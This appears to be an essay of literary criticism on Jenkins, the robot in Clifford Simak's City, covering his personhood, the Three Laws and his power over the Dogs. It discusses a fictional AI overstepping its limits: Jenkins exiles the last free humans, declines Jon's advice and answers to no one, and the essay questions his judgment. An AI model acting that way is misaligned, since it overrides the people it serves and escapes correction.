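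The tales' reverence for Man troubles Simak's editor most, because it seems too deep to be invented and so must come from some forgotten belief. It probably does, since Jenkins, who adored the Websters, brought up the Dogs of "Hobbies". The Dogs have also recently found physical evidence in the form of pieces of a long work titled "Aesop", like one of the eight tales. The title means nothing to them, but the work is presumably a copy of Aesop's fables, a human book about talking animals.

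The legend also undermines Jenkins's case for secrecy. It includes "Aesop", in which a boy makes a bow, and "The Simple Way", in which a man recommends poison. Families tell these stories to their puppies by the fire, and nobody has started killing. That may be partly because the Dogs do not believe the stories. They take most of the legend for a myth, and they doubt the authenticity of the tale containing Jon's answer more than that of any other. Some of them also hold that Dogs invented robots, which would mean that Dogs built Jenkins and made up the family he served.

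## Do critics see Jenkins as a benevolent AI?

Hardly any critics call Jenkins a benevolent AI. Most call him a robot, a servant or a guardian instead. The label would require goodwill, sound judgment and some accountability to those he governs, because a ruler nobody can question does good only while he happens to be right. Critics write a lot about Jenkins's goodwill, less about his judgment, and very little about whether he answers to anyone.

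Simak wrote the original stories before the phrase "artificial intelligence" existed. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a 1955 research proposal, three years after *City* came out.

The most direct link between Jenkins and AI comes from a personal recollection, Auxiliary Memory's *the golden age of science fiction is 56* (2008). The blogger remembers how exciting the idea of an intelligent machine was in 1965. Jenkins came first, followed by Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, and HAL in *2001*. These characters may have led the blogger to study computers. But the blogger is not much impressed by Jenkins's mind, calling him "hardly more than a mechanical Mr. Jeeves", and thinks that owning a Jenkins would be fine, whereas owning Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, would be "a kind of slavery". P.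 G. Wodehouse's Jeeves is far cleverer than his employer and often arranges the man's life without telling him, so the comparison suits the Jenkins of "Huddling Place" better than the blogger seems to intend.

Other critics use the term "AI" when discussing different works by Simak. SF Encyclopedia calls Jenkins a robot and reserves "AI" for the machine pope that robots build in Simak's 1981 novel *Project Pope*. Dewan writes of artificial intelligence in connection with "How-2", where whole automatic factories go on strike. SF Encyclopedia also criticizes Simak's "visible reluctance to understand Computers" in *Project Pope*. If he was still reluctant in 1981, he is unlikely to have meant Jenkins as a serious prediction about machine intelligence in 1944.

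Academic critics have often focused on the end of humanity in *City* rather than on Jenkins. Sýkora summarizes two articles from 2016 without mentioning him. In one, Gerry Canavan compares *City* with Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos*, in which people evolve into small-brained sea creatures. In the other, Juliette Feyel compares it with Michel Houellebecq's *The Possibility of an Island*. Sýkora's own list of the non-human beings who confront humanity in the book includes the Dogs, Lopers, mutants and ants, but no robots. Comparisons of Jenkins with the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find.

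### The kind of people Simak wanted to live with

Many years after finishing the series, Simak said that he had written it in "a revulsion against mass killing" and as a protest against war. He said it also expressed his wish for a world with the gentleness, kindness and courage he thought it needed. He had written the dogs and robots as "the kind of people I would like to live with", and said they had to be dogs or robots "because people were not that kind of folks".

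The war explains much of this. Green Man Review's *Clifford D. Simak's City* notes that Simak, in his foreword, says the book came from disillusion. In Black Gate, Vredenburgh cites Silverberg's claim that Simak wrote "Desertion" in 1943 in direct response to reports of the Holocaust.

Silverberg quotes Simak's statement in his 1995 essay and concludes from it that the book is "an excursion into misanthropy", by a man who had "lost patience with his own species". He also doubts that *City* is really science fiction. Simak made few serious predictions, and Silverberg thinks he was writing a "poetic fantasy" about a time he never expected to come. If so, Simak made Jenkins kind mainly to show what he thought people lacked, and the character is not evidence of whether a real machine would be kind.

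Simak's statement is good evidence that he meant Jenkins to have goodwill. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the label, because Simak was describing good neighbours, who may still be a poor choice to run other people's lives. The virtues he lists do not include good judgment or a willingness to accept correction.

"Misanthropy" also seems a little strong for a book in which Tyler Webster refuses to commit a murder to save the human race, and Kent Fowler gives up paradise because he thinks he owes people the truth. Humans also helped make Jenkins good. Dewan sees him as the keeper of the Websters' memories and sense of morality. If he learned his gentleness from them, then some people were that kind of folks. Simak's complaint makes more sense if it is about what humanity does as a whole.

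David Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, learned from Simak's journals that Campbell at first turned down "Desertion". Sýkora suspects that Campbell disliked the series' idea of people choosing to stop being human. But Campbell eventually printed the story and later bought "Aesop", in which Jenkins deports the last free humans for the good of the dogs, so he can't have found the theme completely unacceptable.

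### Is Jenkins a person?

Dewan's thesis is about whether Jenkins is a person, which is a different question from whether he is good. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued that being a person depends on psychology, not biology, so a nonhuman could be one. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher who writes about machine ethics, reworked Warren's list of traits into six criteria, and Dewan looks for each of them in *City*.

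| Criterion | What it requires | Dewan's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Conscious experience, usually including pleasure and pain | The wild robot Andrew says that facts are sometimes painful |
| Emotionality | The ability to feel happy, sad, angry, loving and so on | Jenkins feels a "warm glow" when he remembers how long the last Dogs stayed with him |
| Reason | The ability to solve new and fairly complex problems | He plans for the Dogs, and asks for advice when the ants defeat him |
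| Communication | The ability to exchange messages on indefinitely many topics | He reaches Jon Webster's sleeping mind by telepathy |
| Self-awareness | A concept of oneself, as an individual or as part of a group | Alone at Webster House, he considers what he is |
| Moral agency | The ability to govern one's actions by moral principles | He guides the Dogs toward peace and refuses to poison the ants |

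The evidence for sentience is the weakest. Andrew is a different robot, and "Facts are painful things at times" could be a figure of speech. Dewan gives a better example under emotionality, in which Jenkins stands among the mounds in the ants' abandoned Building and laughs until he has to hold his sides. He may never have laughed before.

The scene in which the last Dogs leave is more convincing. They ask Jenkins what he will do, and he says he must stay with the Websters. When they point out that there are no Websters, he answers that for him the Websters still live in the stone of the house and in the trees. He has also mildly scolded the Dogs for staying so long on his account.

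On self-awareness, Dewan quotes a passage in which Jenkins catches himself sitting in a chair. Robots don't need to sit, and Jenkins attributes it to "the man in him". He decides that a robot is a man in every way except flesh and blood, and that he is "embedded as deeply in man's social structure as any ant in hers".

Dewan's evidence on reason also bears on Jenkins's judgment. Jenkins asks a human for help, which Dewan counts in his favour. In the other Simak stories the thesis covers, robots admit their mistakes but never ask a human for help.

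Together these examples make a good case that Jenkins is a person. If he is, the blogger at Auxiliary Memory should be as uneasy about owning him as about owning Data. But most of what we learn about Jenkins's inner life comes from "Epilog", which Simak wrote more than twenty years after "The Simple Way". That story shows much less of how Jenkins felt when a whole people depended on him.

Unlike Anderson's list, Warren's earlier one also includes self-motivated activity, meaning activity that is fairly free of outside control. This is probably the hardest criterion for a butler to meet. Dewan returns to it through "How-2", where a lawyer argues that robots are persons because they have free will, can reason and can reproduce. Dewan finds Jenkins's free will in his decision to leave the Earth, which again comes from "Epilog". An earlier example would be his refusal to follow Jon's advice about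 the ants. For reproduction, Dewan cites the wild robots and the Dogs' small helpers, who build more of their own kind, rather than Jenkins.

Meeting the six criteria doesn't prove that Jenkins is good, because they describe abilities that cruel people also have. Joe, the mutant who amuses himself by handing out a philosophy that ends human civilization, would easily meet most of them. Moral agency comes closest to goodness, but it requires only the ability to act on principles, even if those principles are wrong or badly applied.

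Dewan tends to treat the two as the same, calling Jenkins a pacifist and the "moral compass" of three of the tales. Yet Dewan's own summary of "Aesop" gives some reason to doubt Jenkins's judgment. Peter accidentally kills a robin while playing with his new bow among friends. A cobbly then kills one of those friends, a wolf, and Peter shoots the cobbly in retaliation. Jenkins concludes that humans are returning to their warlike nature. He is acting on a principle, but he draws a very large conclusion from an accident and an act of revenge.

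Dewan's evidence supports the view that Jenkins is a person and, in the scenes with the Dogs, that he feels real affection, but it does not settle whether he was fit to decide so much for others.

### Jenkins without the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, whose robots Dewan compares with Simak's, also wrote for Campbell. He worked out his Three Laws of Robotics with Campbell's encouragement, and they are built into nearly all his robots:

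1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Dewan argues that the Laws keep most of Asimov's robots from becoming persons, because they limit what a robot can choose to do and always put humans first. The one exception in the stories Dewan studies is Andrew Martin, the hero of "The Bicentennial Man", who qualifies as a person only if obeying built-in laws counts as moral agency. Andrew buys his freedom and replaces his metal body with artificial organs. Because the public will not accept an immortal as human, he finally has an operation that will kill him, and he gets the recognition he wants just before he dies. Jenkins never asks anyone to recognize him, and he is sitting alone in a chair when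 he finds "the man in him".

Simak's stories never mention the Three Laws, and Dewan says the Laws never restrict the robots in them. But Dewan sees the Laws' influence in the robots' efforts to improve human lives and to save them where they can. Jenkins's main decisions fit this pattern only in part, as we can see by imagining him bound by the Laws.

In "Huddling Place" the Laws might have changed nothing. The First Law does not protect Juwain, who is a Martian, and a robot who thought the trip would harm Jerome could have felt obliged to send the ship away. In "Aesop" the First Law would have made the exile very hard to justify, because it protects only humans and Jenkins could not have put them at risk among the cobblies for the Dogs' sake. In "The Simple Way", if Jon's answer had been an order, the Second Law would have required Jenkins to poison the ants, since the First Law does not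 protect them.

Without Asimov's Laws of Robotics, Jenkins is free to spare the ants and to exile the humans. This independence makes him a better moral agent than most of Asimov's robots, but it also allows him to do more harm.

It also leaves nobody to correct him. In the Asimov stories that Dewan discusses, a robot typically goes wrong and human experts find the fault. Jenkins has no such experts, particularly after Jon seals Geneva. The Dogs can give him a new body for his birthday, but they know too little about the human past to check his reasoning about it. Dewan quotes an Asimov essay that says a machine "becomes frightening in exact proportion" as human control over it decreases. By that measure Jenkins should become more frightening with every story, but Buhlert found him "almost sinister" in "Huddling Place", when he still had a master, and SF Encyclopedia's complaint about his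 servility also concerns the early stories.

### Butler, guardian or god

Critics disagree about what kind of power Jenkins has over the Dogs. The reviewer at Fantasy Literature calls him "ever-helpful", says he is still doing "his best butler impression", and reports that he decides humans would be better off away from the Dogs. This makes the exile sound like a service to the humans. In Dewan's summary, Jenkins exiles the humans to remove their influence on the animals, which fits the story better, since the exiles die out.

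SF Encyclopedia uses the word "monitor" for Jenkins's part in the Dogs' "forced Evolution", which is too weak, because he teaches the Dogs and decides who may live near them. The retrospective reposted by Follow the Credits presents him more as a guardian who keeps the Dogs from learning to kill, which is closer to his role in "Aesop" and "The Simple Way".

The review of *City* at Bob on Books goes furthest, describing Jenkins as partly a product of his programming but also as going "off program" and becoming "a kind of god to the dogs". His power is almost godlike in "Aesop", where he moves a whole population to another world. But the Dogs do not treat him as a god. They remember his birthday, and when he tells them it is time to leave him, they ignore him for as long as they can.

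The same review argues more broadly that apparently "good" technology may eventually destroy people by taking away their need for effort, company and purpose. It does not single out Jenkins, but he is a good example because he harmed Jerome by making it so comfortable to stay at home. This argument is closer to a warning about AI than anything the critics say about Jenkins's later power, and it does not depend on his having any ill will.

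Critics say least about whether Jenkins is answerable to anyone. *City Question 7* comes closest, asking whether a robot should be deciding such things at all. In Dewan's summary of "The Simple Way", Jenkins advises Homer that the Dogs should leave the Earth. This offers a partial defence, because Homer can refuse advice. But he can't weigh it properly unless he knows about the poison.

Dewan also quotes the critic Shaw, who wrote in 2005 that "the memory of humankind" must disappear so that the Dogs can develop their civilization "unhindered". But Jenkins cannot give them a civilization free of human influence while he guides it. He spent generations in a human household, he thinks of himself as part of human society, and he teaches the Dogs the morality he learned from the Websters.
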